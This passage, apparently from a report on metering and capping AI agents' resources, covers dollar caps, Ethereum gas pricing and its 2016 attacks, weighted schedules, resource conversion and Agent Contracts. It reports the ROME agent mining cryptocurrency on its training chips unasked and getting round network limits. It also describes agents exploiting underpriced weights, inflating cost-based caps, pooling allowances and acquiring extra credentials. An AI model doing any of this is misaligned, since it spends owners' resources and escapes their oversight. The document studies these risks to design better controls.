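| GPQA-Diamond, highest group of scores (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold fall | $3.20 |
| Running the best current models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3- to 18-fold rise | $300 to $1,800 |
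| A completed task (*The Price of Intelligence*) | between a 46% fall and a 4.3-fold level | $54 to $426 |

The choice of price index matters even when an agent moves to a newer version of its model. When an agent moves from Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5, an index based on the price per input token would cut a $100 cap to $80. Using the price of the same text instead could raise the cap to $108, because the newer tokenizer can split that text into more tokens.

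The right index depends on the purpose of the cap. An owner who mainly wants to limit losses shouldn't index it to AI prices, since a runaway agent that wastes $100 costs the owner $100 whatever AI prices are. An owner who wants the cap to buy a constant amount of computing could index it to the rental price of a chip. Nebius's price increase for the H100 in October 2026 would then have raised a $100 cap to $117. An owner who wants to hold constant what the agent can achieve would do better to use the price of reaching a given benchmark score, provided that the benchmark resembles the agent's work.

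If the cap is meant to let the agent keep doing its usual jobs, the owner can adjust it using a small index, built by running the same set of typical jobs every few months. The owner should run these separately from the agent's ordinary work, because if the index used the agent's own average cost per job, the agent could raise its cap by using more tokens. Doubling its cost from $2 to $4 a job would raise a $100 cap to $200.

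### What a dollar cap covers

The best argument for dollars is that they cover everything an agent can buy, including web searches, rented servers and payments to people. They also let the owner add up the tokens of different models, each at its own price. With a dollar cap, the owner doesn't need to foresee why an agent might overspend. As Khan points out, a working cap limits the loss from every kind of failure in the catalogue, whether the cause is a loop, an oversized image or a large number of subordinate agents.

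Another advantage is that a seller outside the organisation keeps its own record and wants to be paid. If an agent with administrator rights rents a server in the company's name and deletes the company's logs, the cloud provider will still send an invoice. Sellers can overstate usage, as model providers can with hidden tokens, but the agent can't easily change a seller's records. If the agent must pay from a prepaid balance, the seller can also refuse further orders once the balance runs out.

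This protection doesn't extend to an account the agent opened for itself and funded with its own earnings.

### Resources without a price inside the firm

A meter based on payments misses an agent's use of resources the firm already owns. If an agent runs eight idle H100s in the company's own cluster for ten hours overnight, it uses 80 GPU-hours, but the meter records nothing because the company hasn't bought anything.

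The owner could charge the agent an internal price for the chips. The night's work would cost $360 at Nebius's rental price of $4.50 an hour. The chips alone would use 56 kWh of electricity, which would cost $5.60 at an assumed 10 cents per kWh. Charging only for electricity is reasonable if the chips would otherwise be idle, and it encourages the agent to use them. The rental price makes more sense if the cap is meant to limit how much computing the agent can command, or if other people were waiting for the chips. Any gap between the internal price and the market price gives the agent a reason to exchange one resource for another.

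Free quotas cause a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues removed offers with a price of zero from their data because these don't reflect the real cost of running a model. That makes sense for measuring price trends, but an agent can still use those offers. If five services each gave it 2 million free tokens a day, it could use 10 million a day without spending anything. The owner could charge those tokens against the cap at the price of a comparable paid service, but only if they knew about the accounts. At $3 per million tokens, the charge would be $30 a day, or $900 over thirty days.

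Access rights are harder to price. Giving an agent a password for the customer database or permission to change the company's software costs the firm nothing extra, and neither has a legitimate market price. The owner could estimate the damage an agent might do with each right, but charging that amount against a spending cap would let the agent buy the right. If an administrator's password counted as $500, an agent with a $1,000 cap could have the password and still spend $500 on computing. An owner who doesn't want the agent to have the password needs to withhold it, however much of the budget is left.

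## A purpose-built unit: gas on Ethereum

A dollar cap allows more or less work as prices change. Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs submitted by strangers, avoids this by counting work in its own unit, gas, and letting a market set the price of gas separately. Each computer in the network, called a node, keeps a copy of Ethereum's accounts and programs and runs every transaction itself. A program that never finished would stall every node, so Ethereum's designers needed a meter that could stop it.

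### How gas works

Ethereum's programs, known as smart contracts, are sequences of simple instructions, of which there are about a hundred kinds. A published schedule gives the cost of each instruction in gas. Perez and Livshits, in *Broken Metre*, give the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result. At the costs of early 2020, it used 41,014 gas:

| Step | Gas |
|---|---|
| Starting a transaction | 21,000 |
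| Loading three numbers, at 3 gas each | 9 |
| Multiplying | 5 |
| Writing the result to an unused storage location | 20,000 |

The sender of a transaction also states a gas limit. With a limit of 50,000, this program finishes and the sender pays for the 41,014 gas it used. With a limit of 30,000, it runs out of gas at the last step. The nodes then undo everything the program did, but the sender still pays for the full limit (Heimbach and Babel, 2026, *EVM Workloads in the Wild*). Ethereum also limits the total gas in each block, the batch of transactions that the nodes process together about every 12 seconds.

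The fee is the gas used multiplied by a price in ether, Ethereum's currency. Under the current rules, a base price adjusts automatically to demand, and senders can add a tip to get priority. When Perez and Livshits wrote, the median price was 9.1 gwei (billionths of an ether) and an ether was worth $145, so the example would have cost about 5 cents. A sender in a great hurry might have paid 80 gwei per unit of gas, or 48 cents for the same 41,014 gas.

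A limit of 50,000 gas was enough to run the program at either price, but a limit of 10 cents was enough only at the lower price. Like gas, GitHub's AI Credits are calculated from a schedule, but that schedule's weights are in dollars, so a price change changes the number of credits counted.

Like energy, gas doesn't measure the value of a payment. A simple transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas whether it moves $1 or $1 million.

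### The 2016 attacks and EIP-150

The schedule protects the network only if the gas charged for an instruction reflects the work it causes. In 2016, the instruction EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another program's code, cost only 20 gas even though a node had to read from its disk to run it. On 22 September, an attacker flooded the network with transactions that used the instruction about 50,000 times per block, according to *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (Wilcke, 2016). *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) reported that these blocks could take 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly than usual.

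The attack was cheap. Fifty thousand lookups at 20 gas each come to 1 million gas. Perez and Livshits estimate that 1,500 lookups cost less than a cent at the time, so 50,000 would have cost less than 34 cents.

Soon afterwards, a second attack used an instruction that deletes a program and sends its remaining ether to another account. The instruction cost no gas, even when the nodes had to create a new account to receive the ether, so the attacker could fill the nodes' memory for very little money.

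Two days after the first attack, Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, proposed higher costs for instructions that read stored data. (An EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the form in which developers suggest changes to the rules.) The network adopted them:

| Instruction | What it does | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE | looks up the size of a program's code | 20 | 700 |
| EXTCODECOPY | copies a program's code | 20 | 700 |
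| BALANCE | looks up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| SLOAD | reads a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| CALL | runs another program | 40 | 700 |
| SELFDESTRUCT | deletes a program | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if it creates an account |

At the new cost, 50,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE would take 35 million gas, more than six times the block limit of 5.5 million that Buterin recommended. He derived the costs from a performance target that a node should have to read no more than about 8 megabytes to process a block.

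Raising the charge for a call from 40 gas to 700 would have made many existing programs fail. They calculated how much gas to pass on to another program by subtracting 40 from what they had left, so under the new charge they would have tried to pass on more gas than remained. EIP-150 therefore also changed the rule to let such calls go ahead with most of the remaining gas.

The gas charges set in 2016 became outdated as Ethereum's stored data grew and took longer to search. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* tracks the time SLOAD took relative to its gas charge. The 2016 change lowered this ratio from about 67 to 23, but it later climbed to about 150, more than twice its level before the change. In December 2019, developers raised the charge for SLOAD from 200 to 800 gas and the charge for BALANCE from 400 to 700 (Ethereum Foundation, 2021). In 2021, they raised the charge for reading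 stored data again, roughly tripling it. *EIP-2929* justifies this increase by arguing that the 2016 increases had been too small, and quotes Perez and Livshits as evidence.

### A search for underpriced programs

To test how well gas tracked the resources a program used, Perez and Livshits modified Ethereum node software to record time, memory and storage, then replayed past transactions. Gas did not track time consistently even for simple arithmetic. Multiplication and division both cost 5 gas, but division took about five times as long.

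Perez and Livshits also calculated how closely each resource correlated with gas, using 100,000 blocks from after EIP-150. The correlation was 0.907 for newly used storage, 0.755 for memory and 0.507 for processor time. They describe processor time as "completely uncorrelated" with gas, which overstates the result, since 0.507 is a moderate correlation. A correlation of that size still allows for programs that use little gas but run for a long time.

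They found such programs with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It started with random valid programs and favoured those that used the least gas per second of running time. After 243 rounds, it produced a set of programs that used about 9.9 million gas, roughly a full block at the time, and took 93 seconds to run. Typical transactions on the same machine would have used that much gas in half a second. Since a new block appeared about every 13 seconds, a node with similar hardware would have fallen behind. Perez and Livshits estimated that keeping such nodes behind would cost about 74 cents per block.

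They tested the programs on private machines, not on the live network, using modest hardware considered sufficient for a node. A more powerful server with a faster version of the node software still took 18 seconds. The Ethereum Foundation paid them $5,000 for reporting the problem.

The most effective repair was to geth, the most widely used node software, rather than to the schedule. Its developers improved how it looked up stored data, which cut the time for 10 million gas of these programs from 76 seconds to 3.3. The large test programs also ran 24 to 33 times faster when their data was already cached in memory than when the machine had to fetch it from disk, although they used the same amount of gas. A fixed amount of gas per instruction can therefore be accurate for one state of the machine and badly wrong for another.

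### Several resources in one number

A single gas limit can waste capacity or allow an overload even when the schedule charges accurately for each resource. Suppose that, for each block, a node can spend one second calculating while also spending one second reading from its disk, and that the schedule charges 30 million gas for a second of either. If the limit is 30 million gas, a block that uses equal amounts of both can use only half of each capacity. A limit of 60 million would let that block use both fully, but it would also allow a block with two seconds of disk reading, twice what the node can handle.

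With separate limits of 30 million gas for calculation and 30 million for disk reading, the network can use both capacities fully without exceeding either. A further step, usually called multidimensional pricing, is to give each resource its own floating price. If disk reading became scarce, its price would rise, but programs that only calculate would cost the same.

Heimbach and Babel studied whether the mix of work really changes enough for this to matter. They sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a cheaper and faster network built on top of it that uses the same schedule. Their sample included about 220 million transactions from Ethereum and 257 million from Base. They divided the gas that programs used while running by the type of work:

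| Type of work | Ethereum | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to storage | 34.9% | 25.5% |
| Reading from storage | 22.7% | 29.2% |
| Calculation | 20.2% | 24.3% |

The mix also changed on Ethereum itself. Between January and December, calculation rose from 18.0% to 23.8% of this gas, while writing to storage fell from 35.6% to 32.5%. The limit per block doubled from 30 to 60 million gas that year, which may have caused part of the change. These are shares of gas, not of time or electricity, so if the schedule undercharges for reading, reading's true share of the load is higher than the table suggests.

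Storage is a different problem because it lasts. A program pays once to write to a new location, but every node must keep the data until someone deletes it. In the terms used earlier for agents, the schedule charges for a holding as if it were consumption. Heimbach and Babel estimate that stored data grew by 30 gigabytes on Ethereum and 435 on Base in 2025. On Base, a single contract accounted for 12% of the growth but 0.03% of transactions. On Ethereum, simple transfers used 6.7% of the gas but caused 15.4% of the growth, because many went to new accounts, which cost no more than transfers to existing ones. Heimbach and Babel suggest charging for storage by the byte, through rent or a deposit.

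### Repricing in late 2026

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, adopts part of this approach. It includes two repricings, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes as the first changes since 2021 to the gas cost of using stored data. EIP-8037 raises the cost of creating data and meters it separately from other work. EIP-8038 raises the cost of reading and changing existing data. The Foundation derived the new schedule from a target of roughly three times the current throughput.

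A more general proposal, EIP-8011, would meter several resources separately. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists it in a directory of repricing proposals. Of the two repricings above, only EIP-8037 adds a separate meter.

Some of the increases are large. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum’s Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* reports that the storage charge for creating a contract will rise from 32,000 to 183,600 gas. As in 2016, the main difficulty is existing programs that depend on the old gas charges. When the Foundation replayed past transactions under the new schedule, most had the same result, and most of the problems disappeared with a higher gas limit. But a program with a hard-coded gas allowance may fail whatever limit the sender sets. One Foundation developer estimated that the change could affect about 15,000 contracts.

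Developers had planned to activate the upgrade on Hoodi, the last of its public test networks, on 26 October, but cancelled after a security firm warned about its effect on existing contracts. Changing the proposals would have required new audits and tests, and could have delayed the upgrade until April or May 2027, according to Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility*. On 26 November, developers agreed to keep EIP-8037 as written and try again on Hoodi on 15 December (The Block, *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15*, 2026). On 1 December, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that both repricings would go ahead unchanged. Developers had not set a date for the main network, though CryptoPotato expected late January or early February.

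### A weighted schedule for AI agents

An owner could meter an AI agent in a similar way, with a schedule that gives a weight to each kind of token, tool call and chip time. The example weights below take one ordinary input token of Claude Opus 4.7 as the unit and are based on 2026 prices: $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output; $10 per 1,000 web searches; and $4.50 per hour for an H100 chip.

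| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Input token read from the cache | 0.1 |
| Ordinary input token | 1 |
| Output token, including hidden reasoning | 5 |
| Web search | 2,000 |
| One hour on an H100 | 900,000 |

Suppose the agent reads 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 new ones, writes 2,000, searches the web once and runs a program on an H100 for six minutes. It uses 10,000 + 5,000 + 10,000 + 2,000 + 90,000 = 117,000 units. A token meter would not count the H100 time, which is 77% of the total.

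The owner uses prices only to choose the starting weights. If the chip's rent rose the next day, an hour on it would still count as 900,000 units. But weights based on prices also reflect the seller's profit margins. An owner who runs an open model on rented chips could avoid this by measuring how much chip time each kind of token takes. Other models would need their own weights.

The schedule would also undercount some operations. If running a script counted as 2,000 units regardless of how long it took, a long script could use more resources than its count reflected, as EXTCODESIZE did on Ethereum. It would be safer to count a small fixed number of units for starting the script, plus a set number for each second it runs.

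An agent trained to stay within a budget could find such a gap without understanding the schedule, much as the genetic algorithm found resource-heavy programs by keeping whatever scored best. Before the agent starts work, the owner could run a similar search for the tasks that take the most chip time per unit.

*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) proposes to respond to such gaps automatically, by measuring how often programs normally use each instruction and charging extra for excessive use. An owner could likewise charge more for an agent's searches once it had made far more of them than usual. Perez and Livshits doubt that the mechanism would stop an attacker who planned around it, for example by spreading the work over several instructions. An agent that learned where the surcharge began might avoid it in a similar way.

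As with weighted actions, the agent could trade one resource for another unless the owner also caps some quantities separately, as the Agent Contracts framework does. In this example, the agent could trade an hour on an H100 for 180,000 output tokens.

### Revising the weights

*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends updating gas costs through regular feedback from measured performance rather than treating them as constants. Ethereum changed its gas costs for stored data in 2016, 2019 and 2021, and the next change won't reach the main network before 2027. A unit for AI needs faster revision, given that Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold within a year.

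Someone has to be responsible for revising the weights. Ethereum's developers publish their proposals and debate them in open meetings, while GitHub could raise the weight of some models ninefold in a day. A company with its own schedule could assign revisions to a team that neither sells the tokens nor depends on the agent's output, because the provider and the agent's users would each have a reason to prefer particular weights.

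The team would also need a rule for updating the weights. It could rerun a fixed set of operations every three months, compare the measured resource use with the weights, and correct any weight that was off by more than 25%. It should announce changes in advance but be able to raise a weight immediately if an agent was exploiting it. If it keeps the raw counts of tokens, calls and seconds, it can recalculate old totals with new weights. Ethereum's trouble with fixed allowances suggests that agents and their tools should look up the current weights each time instead of storing them.

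The owner would also have to set limits with some margin, since an agent's resource use can change between planning and acting. Heimbach and Babel estimated the gas for past transactions as if their senders had prepared them up to 20 blocks earlier. The estimate varied for 13.9% of transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base, usually because other transactions had since changed the data. An agent that plans to read a web page could likewise find the page has grown. A generous limit costs little on Ethereum because senders don't pay for unused gas.

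### Recomputing the count

Every Ethereum node recomputes the gas count, which is the hardest part of the system to reproduce. If the producer of a block reported too little gas, the other nodes would get a different total and reject the block. This works because the same program, run on the same data, always uses the same amount of gas. A language model's token count can vary between runs, and customers can't rerun a closed model. Recomputing also takes a lot of computation, since every node repeats the work.

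Ethereum programs can act only through instructions on the gas schedule, but an agent with internet access can use services that have no assigned weight.

Recomputing a count can confirm that it follows the schedule, but not that the weights are right. During the 2016 attack, Buterin reported no disagreement between nodes about the state of the network. Every node could count a lookup as 20 gas while its disk had trouble keeping up. An agent's owner would therefore have to check the weights against measured resource use even if the count were reliable.

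The owner can reproduce part of Ethereum's protection for the count by keeping a log of tool calls, running times and reported tokens outside the agent's control, and having a second party recalculate the total. This would reveal arithmetic mistakes and calls missing from the agent's report, but not a false token count from the provider.

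## Turning one resource into another: the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining

A schedule can record every hour of an agent's chip time without recording what the agent gets in exchange for it. At the end of December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had, without being asked, used chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run calculations for a cryptocurrency's network and receive coins in return, so mining turns computing into money.

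### What the developers reported

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) presents ROME, an open model built for software work. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to favour whatever scored well. During these attempts, ROME could run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems.

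The team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and saw that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic. The agent also got around limits on its network access.

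According to *Let It Flow*, the tasks didn't ask for or require mining. The paper calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of letting a model use tools freely during reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any mission. This goes further than the paper, which doesn't say that the agent wanted money for its task or had any plan for the coins. The agent may have stumbled on mining, and training may simply have failed to discourage it.

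The paper says that the mining diverted computing from training and raised costs, but does not say how many chips the agent used, for how long, or whether it received any coins. It reports no outside check. Axios requested comment for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), but the team and Alibaba did not immediately respond. The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), but an AI system wrote it from press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the mining.

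The miner may not have been ROME. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section on preparing training data, and the team also used other models, including Claude, to produce training examples for ROME.

People also turn other people's computing power into cryptocurrency. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of websites that host AI models, found 43 AI applications that contained mining code, one of them set up to run on A100 chips.

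### What each meter would have shown

The paper gives no readings from any of the six kinds of meter, so this table is reasoning from how each one works:

| Meter | Likely change while the agent mined | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | very small | the agent writes a command, and the mining program then runs without the model |
| FLOPs | very small | an estimate from tokens misses other programs, and mining mostly uses whole-number arithmetic |
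| GPU-hours | none at first | the chips were already reserved |
| Dollars spent | none at first | the agent bought nothing, and any coins were income |
| Energy | a rise if the chips would have been idle, little if they would have been training | working chips draw more power |
| Actions | one or a few | starting a program can be a single call |

GPU-hours and dollars would rise later if the mining slowed the training. If mining took 5% of the chip time, a run that needed 1,000 GPU-hours would take 1,053, adding $132 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. This may be what the paper means by higher costs, but a training run can take longer than planned for many reasons.

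The energy meter is more likely to detect the mining. On the server in the coding-agent test described earlier, a miner that kept the GPUs at 800 watts instead of 150 during ten hours of waiting would add 6.5 kWh.

An owner could also compare tokens with GPU-hours, since the ratio of tokens to GPU-hours falls if mining displaces the model's work. But the ratio also falls for ordinary reasons. In ROME's training, most attempts finished quickly, and a few long ones left many chips underused. Mining that used only this spare capacity wouldn't lower the ratio.

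The firewall detected the mining because it recorded where traffic was going, which none of the six units measures. The log of tool calls then helped to trace the mining because it showed what each call did and when, and a count of calls alone would have been much less useful.

### How far conversion stretches a cap

Suppose an owner sets a separate cap b on each resource, and that the agent can obtain r_ij units of resource j for each unit of resource i. If it converts everything it has into j, it can reach:

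reach of j = b_j + the sum of r_ij × b_i over all other resources i

Suppose an agent is capped at $50 and 10 GPU-hours, and chips rent for $2.50 an hour. It can spend the $50 on 20 more GPU-hours, for a total of 30, three times the cap. If it can also sell chip time at $2.50 an hour, it can instead sell its 10 GPU-hours for $25 and have $75. It can't reach both totals, because it has to give up one resource to get the other.

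An agent that doesn't pay for its chips can gain from turning compute into money even at a terrible exchange rate. Suppose a chip earns $0.10 an hour from mining. An agent with 10 GPU-hours and no money could mine $1 it was never given, while the owner could have rented out the same hours for $25. At this mining rate, 1,000 chips would earn $2,400 a day.

An agent can also exchange resources indirectly. Even if it can't swap tokens for chip time, it could sell answers to customers and rent a chip with the proceeds. If customers pay $10 per million tokens and the agent has an allowance of 2 million, it gets $20, which buys another 8 GPU-hours. The owner should therefore multiply the rates along each possible chain of exchanges and use the best result.

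A chain of exchanges that leads back to its starting resource is dangerous if the product of its exchange rates is greater than 1. Suppose a company's internal price table, of the kind discussed for dollar caps, lists GPU-hours at $1.25 for agents while outsiders pay $2.50. An agent with $50 could buy 40 GPU-hours, sell them for $100, and start again with twice the money. After ten rounds it would have $51,200, unless the GPU-hours or the buyers ran out first.

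A dollar cap can stop this if it doesn't subtract income from payments. A $50 cap on total payments blocks the second purchase, although the agent still holds the $100. If the cap is instead on payments minus income, it never blocks a purchase, because each sale pays for the next one. The owner could also raise the internal price to $2.50 or forbid resale. A resale ban is hard to enforce fully, since an agent that can't resell a chip may still charge customers to run programs on it.

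### Whether one number can cover every conversion

An owner might try to prevent the stretching by valuing all the resources in one unit and capping the total. This works if no exchange can raise the total. Suppose the agent can buy GPU-hours at $2.50 but sell them at only $2.00. Any value from $2.00 to $2.50 per GPU-hour then meets that condition. At $2.50, the caps of $50 and 10 GPU-hours come to $75. Buying an hour leaves that total unchanged and selling one lowers it, so no series of exchanges takes the agent above $75.

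With an internal price of $1.25 and an outside price of $2.50, no valuation of an hour keeps both buying and selling from raising the total. Buying an hour raises the total if the hour counts as more than $1.25, and selling it raises the total if it counts as less than $2.50.

Mathematicians have studied this problem in general. In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) proposed a single definition that covers chemical reactions, communication channels and quantum states. They ask which resources can be turned into which others, at what rate, and whether another resource can help as a catalyst. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) gives a formula for the rate. It uses every way of valuing resources in which a collection's value is the sum of its parts' values and no conversion can increase the total value. Under some technical conditions,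 the best long-run rate from x to y is the smallest ratio of x's value to y's value under any of these valuations.

In the example, the permitted values of an hour range from $2.00 to $2.50. The smallest ratio is 1 ÷ 2.50, or 0.4 hours per dollar, for converting dollars to hours, and $2.00 per hour for converting hours to dollars. The formula therefore returns the example's original buying and selling prices.

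The 2015 paper also explains why a single number rarely describes conversion exactly. It would do so only if an agent could turn x into y whenever x's number was at least as high as y's. A GPU-hour sells for only $2.00, and $2.25 isn't enough to buy one, so an agent can't turn the hour into $2.25 or $2.25 into the hour, whichever has the higher number. A total in dollars can still serve as an upper limit, but it will forbid some combinations that the agent couldn't have exploited.

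Both works treat a catalyst as something that makes a conversion possible without being used up. For an agent, a catalyst could be an account at an exchange or permission to sign contracts. Consumption meters don't record catalysts or any other holdings, but without the catalyst a conversion needs, its rate may drop to zero. An owner can therefore limit what an agent obtains by removing its catalysts, without cutting its working budget.

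Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a version of this for whole markets. Agents could trade among themselves in their own currency, partly insulated from ordinary money. People could exchange one for the other, for example to obtain a budget of AI computing, but regulators would have to control the exchange, perhaps with human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues don't think complete insulation would make sense, because a market with no connection to the human economy would be useless. The proposal is untested, and it depends on agents having no other way to trade value.

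### Transfers between agents

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, August 2026) tested what agents do when they can give each other their resources. The study ran 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents received no instructions to trade or cooperate.

Their currency, called energy, worked like a computing allowance. Each agent started with 38 units and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. An agent that reached zero dropped out. Agents earned more by solving computer security puzzles worth 14, 22 or 34 units, but the whole group got only three puzzles a day. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and transfer energy. Each world lasted up to 25 days.

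In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents made 86 transfers totalling about 135 units, which is under 4% of all the energy they started with or earned. The agents in two of the worlds made no transfers. But 34 of the transfers went to agents that couldn't have covered the next daily charge. Of these, 32 raised the balance enough to cover it, and 30 of the recipients stayed active after their own allowance would have run out.

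The help didn't last long. Agents stayed active for an average of 11 of the 25 days. An agent that neither earned nor received anything would have lasted about eight days at the average rate of about 23 calls a day.

Productive work seems to have been important for transfers. In a separate trial world with no puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and voted on how to share a common supply, but never transferred energy to one another. This shows that transfers don't always appear, but Zhang and Shang ran only one such world, so they can't conclude that transfers always require work.

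Zhang and Shang then removed the consequences of running out of energy. In four worlds, the agents could still see and transfer energy, but none dropped out at zero. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. The agents also made 36 promises of access to tasks, typically in return for support in the election that decided who would hand out the puzzles. Neither model clearly switched from transfers to promises. The results for each model imply that nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds and all of the rise in promises, from 9 to 36, came from the DeepSeek worlds.

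The experiment is also small and artificial. Each model had only two of the four worlds without consequences, and the researchers supplied the transfer button and the elections. Energy had no value outside the simulation. The results show that agents can pool their allowances without being told to, but they can't show how often commercial agents would.

The main lesson for an owner is that separate caps don't hold each agent to its own allowance if agents can transfer allowances. If six agents may each use 10 GPU-hours and can transfer them freely, one agent can use 60. A cap on the group's total still holds, because transfers only move resources within the group. To limit a single agent, the owner has to meter everything it uses, including what it draws from other agents' allowances.

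A meter that reads balances only occasionally can miss loans. Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans, defined as transfers that the borrower returned within a day. Suppose one agent lends another 20 GPU-hours of allowance in the morning, and the borrower repays them from its next allocation before the evening reading. Both balances could look normal, although the borrower had 20 extra GPU-hours to use for part of the day.

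### Permissions that arrive with a purchase

An agent can also gain more from a purchase than a dollar meter records. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) gives the example of a task with a $20 budget for one isolated computer that can only read data. The agent orders the computer at the right price, the payment goes through, and the provider delivers it, but the delivery also includes an administrator's credential that works on outside networks. Every check on the transaction succeeds, even though the agent now has far more power than the owner meant to buy.

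In the second example, the owner allows one active helper, but the agent signs up four free ones under different names, so it spends nothing. In the third, the agent buys a credential and gets a refund. The dollar meter returns the money to the budget, but the credential still works.

A credential can be worth much more than its price. If the credential that came with the $20 computer let the agent order $500 of computing a day on the company's account, the agent could order $15,000 in thirty days. A meter covering that account would record these purchases as they happened, but it would have shown only $20 on the day the agent became able to make them.

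Zhu and Wang propose to separate buying a resource from being allowed to use it. A broker, a program between the agent and its suppliers, receives whatever the agent acquires and keeps it in quarantine. The broker checks with the supplier what the new resource can do, then checks whether combining it with everything the agent already holds would break the owner's rules. If it would, the resource stays in quarantine. Otherwise, the agent never sees the credential itself but gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each use again.

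The broker has to look at the combination of permissions because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An owner might let an agent read confidential files or publish on the internet, but not both. Neither a limit of two permissions nor a price for each would express this rule. Large cloud companies already enforce one rule of this kind. Amazon's cloud, for example, has separate permissions for starting a machine and for giving that machine a particular identity.

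In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless recorded sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test, the two harmless cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a program without authorization. Zhu and Wang chose these cases in advance, so the results show only that the design handles problems they anticipated. Their proofs also assume that every purchase and every protected use passes through the broker and that suppliers describe their products truthfully.

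The broker alone would probably not have caught the mining at Alibaba, because that agent used chips it already had and didn't need to buy anything. A rule about which programs may run on those chips, or which outside addresses the programs may contact, would have addressed the problem more directly.

### Holdings that no unit records

Besides legal rights such as licences, the six units miss several holdings that appear in the cases above:

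| Holding | How an agent might get it | What it could turn it into |
|---|---|---|
| Credential or access right | as part of a purchase | data, payments, computing |
| Account with a free quota | by signing up | tokens or chip time |
| Other agents it has set up | by free enrolment | work under separate caps |
| Control over who gets tasks | by election or appointment | income, votes, favours |
| Favour owed by another agent | by lending or voting | energy, access to tasks |

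The owner's inventory of credentials, accounts and subordinate agents should state what each item allows, who can use it and when it expires. The owner should regularly compare the inventory with the suppliers' records of active keys and accounts, because the agent may have left something out. When a job ends, the owner should cancel every item the agent acquired for it. As the refund example shows, a budget that has returned to zero doesn't mean these items have been cancelled.

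An inventory of favours would be much less reliable. A search for promise-like wording in Zhang and Shang's simulations flagged 169 candidates, but many were only requests or hypothetical remarks. Their audited counts add up to 54 promises of access to tasks, of which agents fulfilled 15. Some of the unfulfilled promises depended on the promising agent winning an election. In one case, an agent offered another a task in return for its support, won the election, gave all three available tasks to others and later admitted breaking its promise. An owner who counted every promised favour as if it would be fulfilled would greatly overstate what the agents could collect.

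It may be easier to remove what agents would trade favours for. The main comparison covered twelve worlds that held the same elections. In six, the elected agent handed out the tasks, and the audit found 10 promises of access. In the other six, the system assigned tasks at random, and the audit found none. However, the worlds with random assignment averaged nearly three more days on which available work went unassigned.

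## Capping several quantities at once: Agent Contracts

An owner who wants to limit both an agent's spending and its web searches can cap each in its own unit and stop the agent when it reaches either cap. In January 2026, Ye and Tan proposed a framework for this called Agent Contracts, which also covers how an agent divides its budgets among the helpers it creates.

### What a contract limits

A contract states the task, the tools the agent may use, the conditions for success, a time limit and a list of budgets. Ye and Tan's example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, ten rounds of work and $5 of outside costs. A contract can also cap web searches and computing time.

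The contract ends when the agent exhausts any one of these budgets. An agent that has spent only $1 of its $5 must still stop after its 50th call. With a single weighted total, it could have used the unspent $4 to make more calls. Separate gas limits for calculation and disk reading would work the same way on Ethereum.

Ye and Tan summarise how close an agent is to stopping in one number:

utilisation = the largest of (time elapsed ÷ time allowed) and (amount used ÷ budget) for each resource

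Suppose the agent in the example has used 30,000 tokens (30%), 45 calls (90%), $2 (40%) and half its time. Its utilisation is 90%, the highest of the four figures, so a monitor set to warn at 80% would already have issued a warning.

The software can also show the agent its remaining budgets so that it can economise. Language models often exceed a tight budget that appears only in their instructions, so Ye and Tan also use a separate program that adds up the agent's use after each action and stops it at the limit. The program gets a call's token count only when the call ends, so one long answer can take the agent past its cap.

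### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that can create helpers could multiply its budget by giving each helper a budget as large as its own. If an agent with 100,000 tokens gave three helpers 100,000 each, and each helper did the same for three more, the last nine would have 900,000 tokens between them.

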